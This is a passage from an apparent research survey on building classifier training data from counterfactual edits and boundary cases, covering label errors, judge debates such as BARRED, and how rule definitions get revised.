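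To compare this loss with the gain, Joshi and He use test data in which the shortcut features are pure noise. They define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its score and the score of the rule that ignores the shortcut. Without edits, the error is 1/6. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if

*a* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

This threshold appears to be too high. The proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited deciding features, which both follow the label in the test data. With that term restored, the error after incomplete edits is

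1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − 2*a*/(1 + *a*) = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)),

which is greater than 1/6 when *a* is less than 1/2. The proposition's main point survives the correction, with a less pessimistic number. For four deciding features of equal strength, the corrected formula gives:

| Features that the edits change | Share *a* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No edits at all | – | 0.167 |
| One of four | 0.25 | 0.300 |
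| Two of four | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Three of four | 0.75 | 0.071 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0 |

In this model, changing the same single feature in every edit nearly doubles the error, and changing the same two features leaves it unchanged. The formula does not cover datasets in which different edits change different features.

The model also adds up evidence from separate features, whereas a single unmet condition decides the label under the GPS rule. The same gap can still occur under that rule. If every edit replaces an employee with a relative, both versions of every pair contain a disclosed position that belongs to one individual. A classifier can then label every pair correctly by looking for an employee, without checking whether a position is disclosed or belongs to one individual, and it may flag the reply that Marta Ruiz is four stops away. Each condition in a definition therefore needs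 its own edits, and a crowd worker who only has to reverse the label leaves no record of which conditions still lack them.

### Training on one type of edit

Natural language inference has no written list of conditions, so Joshi and He sorted the edits into six grammatical types instead: inserting words, deleting words, replacing single words, replacing phrases, changing numbers and changing negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. Each test set contained originals and edits of one type.

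In the main results, training on one type lowered accuracy on the other types in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest drop was from 69.3% to 55.0%, on negation tests after training on insertions. However, these comparisons all used the same sample of unedited pairs, and the sample seems to have been a lucky one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples, the average score for unedited data was lower on every type. Training on replaced words or replaced phrases then beat unedited data on all six types, and only insertions still did harm:

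| Type of edit in the test | Unedited training data | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 71.4 | 79.0 |
| Deleted words | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Replaced words | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Replaced phrases | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Changed numbers | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Changed negation | 66.8 | 57.8 |

The negation test has only 80 examples, so the nine-point drop is about seven answers. Edits also did better in the experiment on yes/no questions. Replacing single words in 683 of 9,427 training examples raised accuracy on all five types of test by 2 to 12 points. Edits to negation lowered accuracy on two other types by 2 to 3 points.

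The harm nearly disappeared when edits made up a small part of a large dataset. With 7,000 inference pairs, 10% of them edits of one type, the score on each type of test fell by no more than 1.5 points. The unedited pairs presumably gave the model enough evidence about the features that the edits didn't change.

Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions only and added the other types one at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and with all six it exceeded the result for unedited data. This is better evidence for varied edits than the tests on single types, because MNLI contains no edited sentences.

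The edits also strengthened an old shortcut. In SNLI, hypotheses with a word such as "not" are most often contradictions. That share was even higher in the edited data, since inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On two sets of pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Edits might have worked better for film reviews than for inference because each edit covered more of the features that decide the label. A review usually states its opinion many times, so a worker has to change several words and phrases to reverse it. In an inference pair, changing one word is often enough. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and reviews also differ from sentence pairs in other ways.

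### Edits guided by a codebook

An editor with a written definition can decide before starting which features to change. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) applied this idea to sexism, which has no generally agreed definition. The paper sorted statements from psychologists' questionnaires on sexist attitudes into categories. One questionnaire covers attitudes that sound kind but belittle women, such as the belief that women are pure and need protection. The categories became a written guide for annotators. Crowd workers learned the guide, used it to label posts, and made minimal edits that turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones.

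These edits only turn examples of the concept into non-examples. That suits a definition in which every condition has to hold, because breaking one condition is enough. Turning a non-example into an example can take much more work. The conversation about the broken vase would need four changes to become a breach of the GPS rule, and the result would hardly resemble the original.

A codebook can also reveal that editors keep making the same kind of edit. To make the post "Women are too pure for politics" non-sexist, one worker might write "Saints are too pure for politics", which removes the group, and another might write "Women are too rare in politics", which removes the belief. If every worker removes the group, the word "women" appears only in the sexist version of each pair, and a classifier could then flag harmless posts because they mention women. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and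 Unintended Bias* (2022) examines this kind of risk for sexism and hate speech, where a classifier can end up flagging more posts by the people it should protect. Asking workers for both kinds of edit would avoid this particular shortcut.

### Small edits and varied edits

The case for minimal edits is that every extra change might introduce a new shortcut. But editors who look for the smallest change tend to repeat a few easy edits, such as inserting "not" or swapping a word for its opposite. These edits leave many of the features that decide the label untouched, and they can produce sentences that nobody would write.

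Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, tried looser edits. Their program extracts the things a review sentence mentions, such as the film and its plot devices. A version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, then writes a new sentence that must mention the same things. One version was trained only on positive reviews and another only on negative ones, and the program uses the one trained on reviews with the opposite opinion to the original sentence. Depending on the variant of the method, the new sentence begins with either the first word of the original or its longest opening that expresses no opinion.

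They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from film reviews. In every set except the first, 2,203 of these were edits:

| Source of the edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Program that deletes or replaces key words | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Program that swaps key words for antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Looser edits that keep the first word | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
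| Looser edits that keep a neutral opening | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Minimal edits by people | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser edits did better than both programs that made minimal edits. Human edits, which were also minimal, had a clear lead on Twitter and roughly matched the looser ones elsewhere. So the minimal programs may have been held back more by the quality of their edits than by the size. For example, the antonym program changed "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" to "Fortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", but later in the same sentence the writer says he can't wait to buy the game, so the sentence is positive both before and after the edit.

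Howard and colleagues also varied how loose the edits from their own method were. They generated several candidates for each sentence and kept either the one closest to the original or the one furthest from it. The closer edits scored 0.8 points higher on Twitter, 0.5 higher on Amazon and 0.1 lower on Yelp. Dropping the requirement that edits mention the same things as the original lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary film reviews. They conclude that the best edits are looser than minimal ones but still resemble the original. The evidence for an exact optimum is weak, since the differences are small and all come from sentiment tasks.

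The gains also may not come from contrast. The researchers read 50 of the edits that keep a neutral opening, and only about half had changed the opinion. GPT-2 had also learned to write positive and negative sentences from a separate set of labelled film reviews, so its edits could pass on information that the classifier trained without edits never had.

Edits in a dataset can be both small and varied if different pairs change different things. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and measured how much their changes overlapped. Both workers changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed. The researchers then randomly kept one edited version of each review. Keeping both would have added variety without making either edit larger.

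### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write edits in bulk, but for several years human edits remained better training data. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) found that human edits were better than model-written ones for harmful-language detection. More recent work has mostly tested open models, which are smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, prompted three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Each model had to pick out the words that mattered most, find replacements that pointed to a new label, and substitute them. The tasks were inference and sorting sentences into seven topics, such as politics and travel. The researchers then trained a multilingual version of BERT on the original texts in all six languages,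 with and without the edits.

Adding the edits improved 14 of 18 results for inference but only 8 of 18 for topics. English improved in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.0 points, and Swahili got worse in all six, by 1.3 to 8.1 points. The topic scores move in steps of 1.01 points, which implies 99 test sentences per language, so some of these changes reflect only one or two answers. The sets with edits were larger, which should have given them an advantage.

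The topic edits gave poor results even though they changed a classifier's prediction more often than the inference edits did (73% to 92% of the time, against 34% to 51%). That rate is the usual measure of an edit's success, but Wang and colleagues found that the topic edits often changed the prediction without changing the correct label. For example, replacing "minister" with "engineer" in a sentence about an election may lead a classifier to answer "science and technology", though the sentence is still about politics.

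Such an edit crosses the classifier's decision boundary but not the concept's, so adding it to the training data with the new label teaches the classifier to repeat its mistake. Models also returned the original text unchanged in 6.7% of topic edits and 2.1% of inference edits, which left the same text in the training data with two labels. Removing unchanged texts and texts in the wrong language improved the results overall.

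In *MACRO*, a system from some of the same researchers, the model trains to write better edits before anyone uses them as data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, describe three steps:

1. The model writes ten edits of each text, all aimed at a new label.
2. A formula scores each edit. It rewards reaching the target label, doing so by a wide margin, and staying close to the original text.
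3. The model trains to prefer the highest-scoring edit of each text to the lowest-scoring one.

The formula makes it possible to measure the tradeoff between small edits and effective ones. Removing the reward for staying close to the original led the model to make edits that changed its prediction more often but strayed much further from the original. Removing the reward for reaching the target label led to closer edits that succeeded less often. With all the rewards in place, edits had a 12.55% higher success rate, in relative terms, than those from prompting alone and stayed slightly closer to the original texts.

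To test the edits as training data, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on two tasks in seven languages. One task was sorting sentences by topic and the other was sorting Bible verses by theme. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Edits added to the training data | Topics | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| From prompting alone | 91.8 | 75.2 |
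| From a model trained only on the highest-scoring edits | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| From MACRO | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Prompted edits lowered accuracy on both tasks, while MACRO's edits raised it very slightly on both. Judging from the steps between scores, each language has 204 test sentences and 111 test verses, so MACRO added about 9 correct answers out of 1,428 for sentences and 3 out of 777 for verses. Many of the test items are translations of one another, so the effective sample is even smaller. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the results are weak evidence of how the edits affect accuracy on new data.

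No person checked whether MACRO's edits changed the correct label. The same model wrote each edit, judged whether it had the new label and was then trained on the result. Optimised edits could therefore be better at changing the model's prediction without being more correct, although the small rise in accuracy suggests they did less damage than prompted ones.

Open-book question answering makes it easier to change the correct answer, because the answer depends on a passage that an editor can rewrite. If a passage says a bridge opened in 1932, changing the year to 1941 changes the correct answer, regardless of when the bridge actually opened. *CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) used such edits to train small models to imitate a larger one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a new answer of the same kind, such as another date or another person, and rewrote the passage to support it.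 Kehelella and Dutta kept an edit only if the larger model gave the new answer and the edited passage made that answer more likely.

They compared training on pairs of original and edited examples with training on the same small number of examples, all originals. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, 32 pairs raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 8.77 points for the T5 family of small models. Training on pairs also gave better results on three datasets from outside the training data. This fits the earlier finding that edits help most when there are few examples. The pairs may also help because usually only one detail of a passage decides the answer, so a single edit can change everything that matters. The GPS rule has four conditions, and no single edit can change them all.

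## Deciding the correct label close to the boundary

Breaking a condition, writing about a neighbouring concept and editing a real text all produce an example with an intended label, but that label may be wrong. Mazza and Levi give a clear case from BARRED, their system for generating training data. For the GPS rule, they wanted a negative example in which any coordinates belonged to landmarks or general locations. Their generator, GPT-5-mini, wrote a conversation in which the agent names three technicians and gives the latitude and longitude of each. The conversation plainly breaches the rule, but its intended label was "no breach".

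The generator had broken no condition. It can also break two conditions when asked to break one, but then the label is still correct. Or it can misread the definition. If the company counts agency drivers as employees and the generator doesn't, every "near miss" about an agency driver will actually be a breach, so its label will be wrong.

### How one wrong label removes a condition

Near misses are more likely to be mislabeled than typical negatives. Suppose a generator fails 20% of the time when it tries to break a condition. A typical negative should break all four conditions of the GPS rule, so its label is wrong only if all four attempts fail, with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. A near miss should break only one condition, so its label is wrong 20% of the time.

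If the errors are independent, all four near misses have the right label 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Exactly one is wrong another 41% of the time (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³), and two or more are wrong the remaining 18% of the time. A learner that looks for a conjunction loses one condition for each mislabelled near miss, so on average it loses 0.8 of the four conditions.

A spot check of the whole dataset can easily overlook labeling errors among the near misses. Suppose a dataset has 900 typical negatives and 100 near misses, and a fifth of the near misses are mislabeled. With about 21 wrong labels in total, an auditor would still report that 98% of the labels are correct. An overall figure, such as the agreement rate for DynaBench's training dialogues, is therefore weak evidence about the near misses unless the annotators count them separately.

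Writing more near misses for each condition helps if their errors are independent. With five per condition, a learner that follows the majority keeps each condition 94% of the time and all four conditions 79% of the time. Writing more doesn't help when the generator has misread the definition, because all five near misses can then have the same error.

### An advocate and two judges

BARRED tries to catch these errors with a debate between copies of a language model. It needs only the rule and a few unlabelled examples, which for the GPS rule were ten random customer-service transcripts. It then works as follows:

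1. The model lists *dimensions*, which are ways in which conversations can vary that affect whether the rule applies. For a rule about repeated messages, one dimension might be the number of repeats and another might be how the wording changes.
2. For each dimension, the model lists possible values and gives each a probability. This technique, from *Verbalized Sampling*, makes it less likely to return only the most familiar values.
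3. The program randomly picks a dimension, one of its values and a target label.
4. The model writes a conversation that fits all three. Its instructions ask for "a challenging boundary case, rather than a trivial one". It also writes a justification of the label.
5. An *advocate* argues for the target label and never changes its position. Two *judges* label the conversation independently. One has instructions to be lenient about what meets the criterion, and the other to be strict.
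6. If they do not all agree, the judges read the other arguments and answer once more.
7. If both judges accept the target label, the conversation joins the training set. If not, the model rewrites it in response to their objections, keeping the same dimension, value and label, and a new debate begins. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program discards the conversation.

GPT-5-mini plays every part, and the process continues until there are 1,000 examples for the rule.

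In one published example, the rule requires the agent to give a set reply when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The target label was negative, and the chosen value was that replacing a word with its opposite changes a message's meaning, so the new message should not count as a repeat.

The model wrote a conversation about a parlay, a bet with several "legs" that must all win. The user asks whether adding legs increases the payout, then whether adding them decreases it, then whether removing them decreases it. One judge accepted the negative label, and the other objected that all three questions express the same idea. In the second round the judges swapped sides, so they still disagreed. The model then dropped the question about adding legs decreasing the payout and added one about cashing out a bet early.

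The new label is safer because the conversation contains at most two versions of one message, so it can't contain three under any reading of "rephrase". But the new conversation is also further from the boundary. The generator is instructed to write difficult cases, while the debate tends to keep cases that two judges can agree on, so the accepted examples may be easier than the ones the generator first wrote.

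The parlay example also has a problem that the debate did not fix. Its note on the target label describes a negative as three or fewer repetitions, although the rule takes effect at three. Under that description, the original conversation was a negative even if all three questions were the same.

### What the debate contributed

To measure the value of the debate, Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on data with and without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

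| How the training data was checked | Human-annotated test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, with rewriting | 85 | 99 |
| No check | 58 | 65 |
| One model criticises and rewrites its own output | 53 | 65 |

On tests with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, 53% is barely better than guessing. The paper attributes self-criticism's poor result to the lack of an opposing view, since a single model tends to reinforce its first judgement.

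The paper doesn't name the task or the trained model behind these figures, and the full method's pair of scores matches none of the paper's main results. The comparison also changes several things at once, since data from the full method has passed two judges and a second round of argument, and the model has rewritten the rejected cases. A plain vote by two judges might provide most of the benefit, but the experiment doesn't test this.

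For a task in which judges check an AI agent's plans, Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates. In more than 30% of them, the judges did not agree with the target label from the start. If these debates produced the full 1,000 examples, about 26% ended in rejection. The 26% is an estimate of how often the judges objected, not of how often the label was wrong.

The main results compare trained classifiers with models that only received the rule in a prompt. The table gives accuracy on the human-annotated tests, which have between 112 and 200 examples each:

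| Classifier | Repetition | GPS rule | Agent's plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |

Training greatly improved both small models, but the paper overstates the result when it claims that its trained models consistently beat every alternative. GPT-5-mini tied with the best of them on the GPS rule and was one or two points behind on repetition and plans, a difference of about two or three answers. The gap was large only on health advice. On the other tasks, the practical gain is that a small, fast classifier can do about as well as the slower reasoning model that wrote its training data.

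Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a vendor, so independent replication would be valuable. Their main text also doesn't compare boundary cases with typical ones. In one experiment, accuracy rose as they increased the number of dimension values, but with diminishing gains. This supports variety in the training data. To measure the value of boundary cases, they would have needed a second dataset of typical examples, with the same number of values and the same checks.

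### Wrong labels, undecided cases and conflicting readings

Judges can reject an example for reasons that need different remedies. The conversation about the three technicians had the wrong label, and both judges said so in both rounds. The rewritten version was a good negative, in which the agent refuses to locate any technician and gives the coordinates of two service centres.

Wrong labels can also come from a condition that the generator didn't account for. In one debate about plans, the generator was supposed to write a valid plan with a confusing closing tag. It got the tag right, but the plan relied on a tool that the instructions didn't make available. A judge noticed that this made the advocate's label wrong.

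In one health-advice example, two judges disagreed about the label. The target was a reply that lists symptoms without giving advice, and the model described the discharge and redness typical of several kinds of conjunctivitis. One judge thought this counted as advice because it could influence somebody's medical decisions. The other disagreed, and neither changed position. The rule doesn't specify whether information that people might act on is advice, so more debate was unlikely to help.

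The model's rewrite removed the symptoms, which the example was supposed to cover. In a separate debate about ingredients in flu vaccines, the lenient judge raised a similar objection but then conceded, so that conversation entered the training set labeled "no advice". Whether the classifier learned anything about medical information therefore depended on which judge happened to concede.

Readers can also be certain of their labels and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what the author meant. An employment lawyer may be sure that the GPS rule doesn't cover a self-employed courier, who isn't an employee, while a dispatcher may be equally sure that it protects anyone who drives a van for the company.

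Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, provide a formula that helps to separate these problems. Each reader answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A reader who answers only "permits" gets a score *x* of 1, and one who answers only "prohibits" gets 0. Saying yes to both or no to both gives 0.5. If *x̄* is the average score of ℓ readers and *s*² is the variance of their scores, the disagreement is

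*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = (4/ℓ) Σₖ *x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4*s*²

The sum measures how unsure the individual readers are, and 4*s*² measures how much they differ from one another. Dong and colleagues average *d* over many cases to compare whole policies, but the two parts are also useful for a single training example. Suppose four readers assess an example with the intended label "no breach":

| Readers' scores | Unsure | Differ | Likely problem |
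|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | The label is wrong |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | The rule leaves the case undecided |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | The readers interpret the rule differently |

A check that only asks whether the readers accept the label would reject all three examples without distinguishing between them.

The readers can be language models with different invented identities, such as a university administrator and a student activist. In a preliminary test on university speech policies, Dong and colleagues found a substantial correlation between the simulated scores and those from real people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked badly on texts that sounded decisive but led to disagreement in practice. To find revealing cases, the team gave GPT-5 pairs of alternative policies and asked for cases that comply with one and violate the other. The same method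 would work for two candidate readings of one rule, such as "employees on the payroll" and "anyone who delivers for us", where the courier fits only the second.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, use a less laborious version of the idea to build training data for content moderation. They label the same content under two wordings of one policy. They use differing labels to find ambiguous wording, which they revise, and people settle the edge cases. *VariErr NLI* (2024) has human annotators explain their labels and then judge whether each label and explanation is valid. A label judged invalid is probably a mistake, while two different labels judged valid for the same item are more likely to reflect real ambiguity.

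### Dropping, labelling or sending back an undecided case

Dropping undecided cases keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but the classifier will still have to label such cases in use, based on how it generalizes from the remaining examples. That may be acceptable for a rare case, but if self-employed couriers deliver half the company's parcels, the company will be leaving an important decision to the classifier.

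A default label, such as "no breach unless the rule clearly applies", at least makes the answers consistent, which they may not be if labellers settle each case separately. The default also adds to the definition, so it should be written there, where the definition's author can object to it.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found inconsistent labels for a boundary case in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests under a written policy. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. It doesn't settle whether a passenger may upgrade out of basic economy and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised its tasks, they allowed this in one task and refused it in another, but left the policy unchanged. In training data, two such labels would push a classifier to rely on some irrelevant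 difference between the customers.

Cao distinguishes labels that contradict the policy under every reading from cases where the policy allows several readings. Cases with contradictory labels need to be annotated again. If the policy allows several readings, somebody should tighten it, or the test should accept more than one answer. Seven of the 50 airline tasks had this problem. Three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. The gap was 32 points for GPT-5 and about five for each of the other two. Seven tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the effect, but they show how a test with arbitrary labels can penalise a model for a defensible answer.

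Sending the question back to the author takes time, but one answer can settle many examples. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an event-organising assistant that does this. If a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy covers remote talks, the assistant asks the organiser and adds the answer to its policies. For training data, it makes sense to group undecided examples by the question they raise and start with the question that affects the most examples. For example, the answer to "Do couriers count as employees?" might settle hundreds of labels.

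Some of these questions can be found before anyone generates an example. Cao checked each clause of two policies for scenarios it didn't cover, missing edge cases, unclear combinations with other clauses and unstated assumptions. These checks found all 17 loopholes in the study before anyone examined the agents' behaviour. For the GPS rule, the same checks would probably raise questions about the precision of a position, the status of couriers, and what happens if another rule tells the assistant to help customers find their driver.

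### When one model writes, judges and tests

Two judges are less useful when they make the same mistakes. If each misses a wrong label 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both miss it 20% of the time, so the second judge adds nothing. BARRED's judges are copies of the model that wrote the example. Making one lenient and the other strict changes how readily they apply the rule, but both will still accept a wrong label that results from a misunderstanding they share.

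Testing on generated data can hide the same misunderstanding. Mazza and Levi had a person verify every label in their generated tests, so the labels aren't just GPT-5-mini's. But the person saw only the conversations that the generator produced, so the tests still lack any kind of case it never produces. These missing cases may explain part of the trained models' lower scores on the human-annotated GPS test, although that test also seems harder in general.

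However, a trained classifier can be more accurate than the model that judged its training data. GPT-5-mini scored 73% on the human-annotated health test, while GPT-4.1-nano, trained on data that GPT-5-mini wrote and judged, scored 89%. This may be because the training set includes only cases on which a lenient and a strict judge agreed, so GPT-5-mini's less stable answers would have had little influence on the classifier.

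A judge from a different model family should share fewer errors with the generator, and a person can check a small sample for each condition. If someone inspects 30 near misses for the employee condition and finds no wrong labels, the error rate is probably below 10%, because a generator with a 10% error rate would pass that check only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But even a careful outsider can't settle what the author meant, so disputed cases have to go to the author.

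### Asking the author for labels

*Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (Levi, Brosh and Friedmann, 2024) describes an early system for doing this. The classifier is a prompted language model, so the prompt also serves as the definition. The user supplies a short task description and a first prompt. A language model writes cases designed to make the prompt fail, and the user labels them. The model then analyses the errors and proposes a better prompt, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out.

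In one experiment, the first prompt asked whether a film review contained a spoiler. After 50 labelled examples, the revised prompt also covered hints about the plot and emotional reactions that give away an outcome, and it excluded remarks about acting or direction. GPT-4 Turbo reached 88.4% accuracy with generated cases and 83.3% with real reviews instead. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 72.6% and 62.6%. Without the error analysis, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 77.8%.

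The generated cases may have helped partly because they were split almost evenly between reviews with and without spoilers, while most of the real reviews had none. Levi and colleagues also simulated the user by writing a long prompt with detailed preferences and having GPT-4 Turbo apply it to label both the training and test cases. The simulated user had a complete definition from the start, whereas a real user might not know whether a remark about pacing is a spoiler until they see such a review.

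Mocha, a tool for labelling text, is designed for an author who is also learning. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, base it on *variation theory*, the theory that people learn what matters to a concept when one feature changes and the others stay constant. Triangles in different orientations, for example, show a pupil that orientation is irrelevant.

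In their example, a user defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. Grilled cheese doesn't meet this definition, but a language model classifies it as a sandwich, so the tool asks the user. If the user agrees with that label, the definition changes to allow any filling. Later questions can test the number of slices or the kind of bread.

Mocha works on sentences in a similar way:

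1. The user labels some sentences, and the program finds simple word patterns that fit the labels. For restaurant reviews, it might learn that "delicious" or "good" signals a comment about the product.
2. GPT-4o edits a labelled sentence so that it still matches the pattern but belongs to another category, for instance by using the phrase "good but overpriced" to make it about price.
3. The program keeps the edit only if the pattern still matches and the language model gives it the new label.
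4. The user accepts or rejects the new label, and the program updates its patterns.

The edits therefore target the program's current decision boundary, and the user decides where the concept's boundary lies.

Eighteen people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each, in varying order. They labelled either restaurant and shop reviews or sentences from tales that express emotions. The first version showed edits made without the patterns, the second used the patterns, and the third also greyed out the unchanged words. Participants labelled an average of 84.6 examples with the third version, against 70.8 with the first and 69.7 with the second. They also felt they learned more about the data with the third version. Since the first two versions performed about the same, the gain in speed came from greying out the unchanged words. There was no significant difference in mental workload.

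Adding the labelled edits to the training data raised F1 for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. One participant's score fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The edits also made the training set larger, so part of the gain may come from having more labels. In some cases, the real sentences included too few examples of a category for the program to learn any pattern, and the edits supplied more. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used each participant's own final labels as the correct answers. That suits a tool for learning one person's concept, but it can't show whether the person's definition was good.

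### How boundary cases change the definition

Several of Mocha's users changed their definitions as they worked. One widened the label "service" to include comments about staff. Another decided that a doctor's surgery sells its service as a product, and added the label "product" to a sentence previously labelled only "service". An edit can make a user notice a part of the original sentence they had overlooked, and they then have to decide whether it matters.

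The program can also influence the user's labels. One participant labelled a generated sentence as both sad and fearful after noticing that it matched the program's pattern for fear, and said they would probably have labelled it just "sad" without that context. A tool that suggests a label for every difficult case may shift the user's definition towards the model's interpretation. Hiding the suggestion until the user has answered would reduce this risk but might slow labelling.

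Professional moderators revise their definitions in much the same way. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content-moderation experts and studied 20 of the definitions they used at work. The experts began with representative images, then searched for borderline ones and refined the wording. They found it hard to do this search efficiently.

The researchers built a system to help with this search. For a concept such as healthy food, it retrieves a group of real images that all bear on one question, such as how much creamy dressing a salad can have and still count as healthy. The user labels the images and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle is fine. A language model then writes several new versions of the definition, and the system keeps the one with the highest F1 on all the user's labels so far.

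Nine people used this system for one concept and searched for borderline images by hand for another. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The table shows the average F1 of the classifier before and after each session, measured against the participant's own labels for 200 test images:

| Concept and method | Initial description | Revised definition |
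|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The gains were larger with the system, but each row covers only four or five people. The two healthy-food groups also started so far apart that comparing them has little value. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the group that searched by hand probably had a simpler idea of healthy food and less room to improve. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people find the search difficult. One participant couldn't think of queries that would contradict the definition because its borderline was unclear. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a similar aid for moderation policies, which generates more test cases around each failure before the user revises the prompt.

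Revising a definition can make earlier labels wrong. If the parcel company changes "employees" to "employees and contractors", the courier's conversation becomes a breach. Marta Ruiz's coordinates were already a breach, and the broken vase and the customer's father still fall outside the rule. Typical examples keep their labels through most revisions, but any boundary example that depends on the revised condition needs to be checked again. These are easy to find if the writer recorded which condition each example breaks. If outdated labels aren't corrected, they can cause later revisions to drift back toward the old definition. The system in *Agile Deliberation* scores each new definition on labels from every round, including any that the user gave before changing their mind.

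## Boundary examples compared with typical examples

Boundary examples take more effort than typical ones to write, to check, and to relabel when the definition changes. Whether they are worth it depends on what the same effort would have achieved with typical examples. Few experiments make that comparison, and most that come close also change something else.

### What a fair comparison requires

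Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether near misses improve its classifier for the GPS rule. It could train one classifier on 500 breaches and 500 typical negatives, and a second on the same set with 250 of the typical negatives replaced by near misses. Adding 250 near misses without removing any typical negatives would enlarge the training set and change its class balance, and either change can alter a score by itself.

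Six things should stay the same:

- the definition, because writing near misses often exposes gaps in the wording, and both training sets should use the repaired version;
- the generator, because a stronger model may write better examples of either kind;
- the number of examples;
- the class balance;
- the label checks, because near misses start with more wrong labels;
- the cost.

The company cannot compare near misses with typical negatives at both equal numbers and equal cost, because more near misses fail the checks. If the checks reject a quarter of the near misses and almost none of the typical negatives, 250 accepted near misses take about 333 attempts, while 250 typical negatives take only slightly more than 250. The company therefore needs one comparison with equal numbers to measure how useful a near miss is for training, and another with equal budgets to decide which kind to buy.

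It also needs three test sets. Typical cases would show whether the near misses had made the classifier less confident about clear breaches. Boundary cases from another source, such as a person or an unrelated model, would show whether it had learned the rule or only patterns specific to the generator. Real conversations would show how much the difference matters when near misses occur at their natural rate. The company should also repeat the training with several samples, since one lucky sample seems to have distorted Joshi and He's main comparison of edit types.

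No published study seems to meet all of these requirements. Shieldstral's ablation added millions of generated examples along with the contrasts, and BARRED's experiments had no version with only typical examples. Some studies of counterfactual edits matched the number of examples and used new test data, but crowd workers made those edits without a written definition.

### Plausible and implausible wrong answers

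One experiment does isolate how plausible the negatives are. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained open language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They trained two separate versions, or "heads", of each model. The positive head learned to give correct answers a high probability, and the negative head learned to do the same for wrong answers. To answer a test question *q*, the combined system, which they call Likra, scores each option *a* by

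score(*a*) = log *p*⁺(*a*|*q*) − log *p*⁻(*a*|*q*)

and picks the option with the highest score. For the question "What can a flower become?", the positive head might find "a fruit" and "a leaf" about equally likely. If the negative head gives "a leaf" a much higher probability than "a fruit", the subtraction settles the choice in favour of the fruit.

| Model | Before training | Positives only | Positives and negatives |
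|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |

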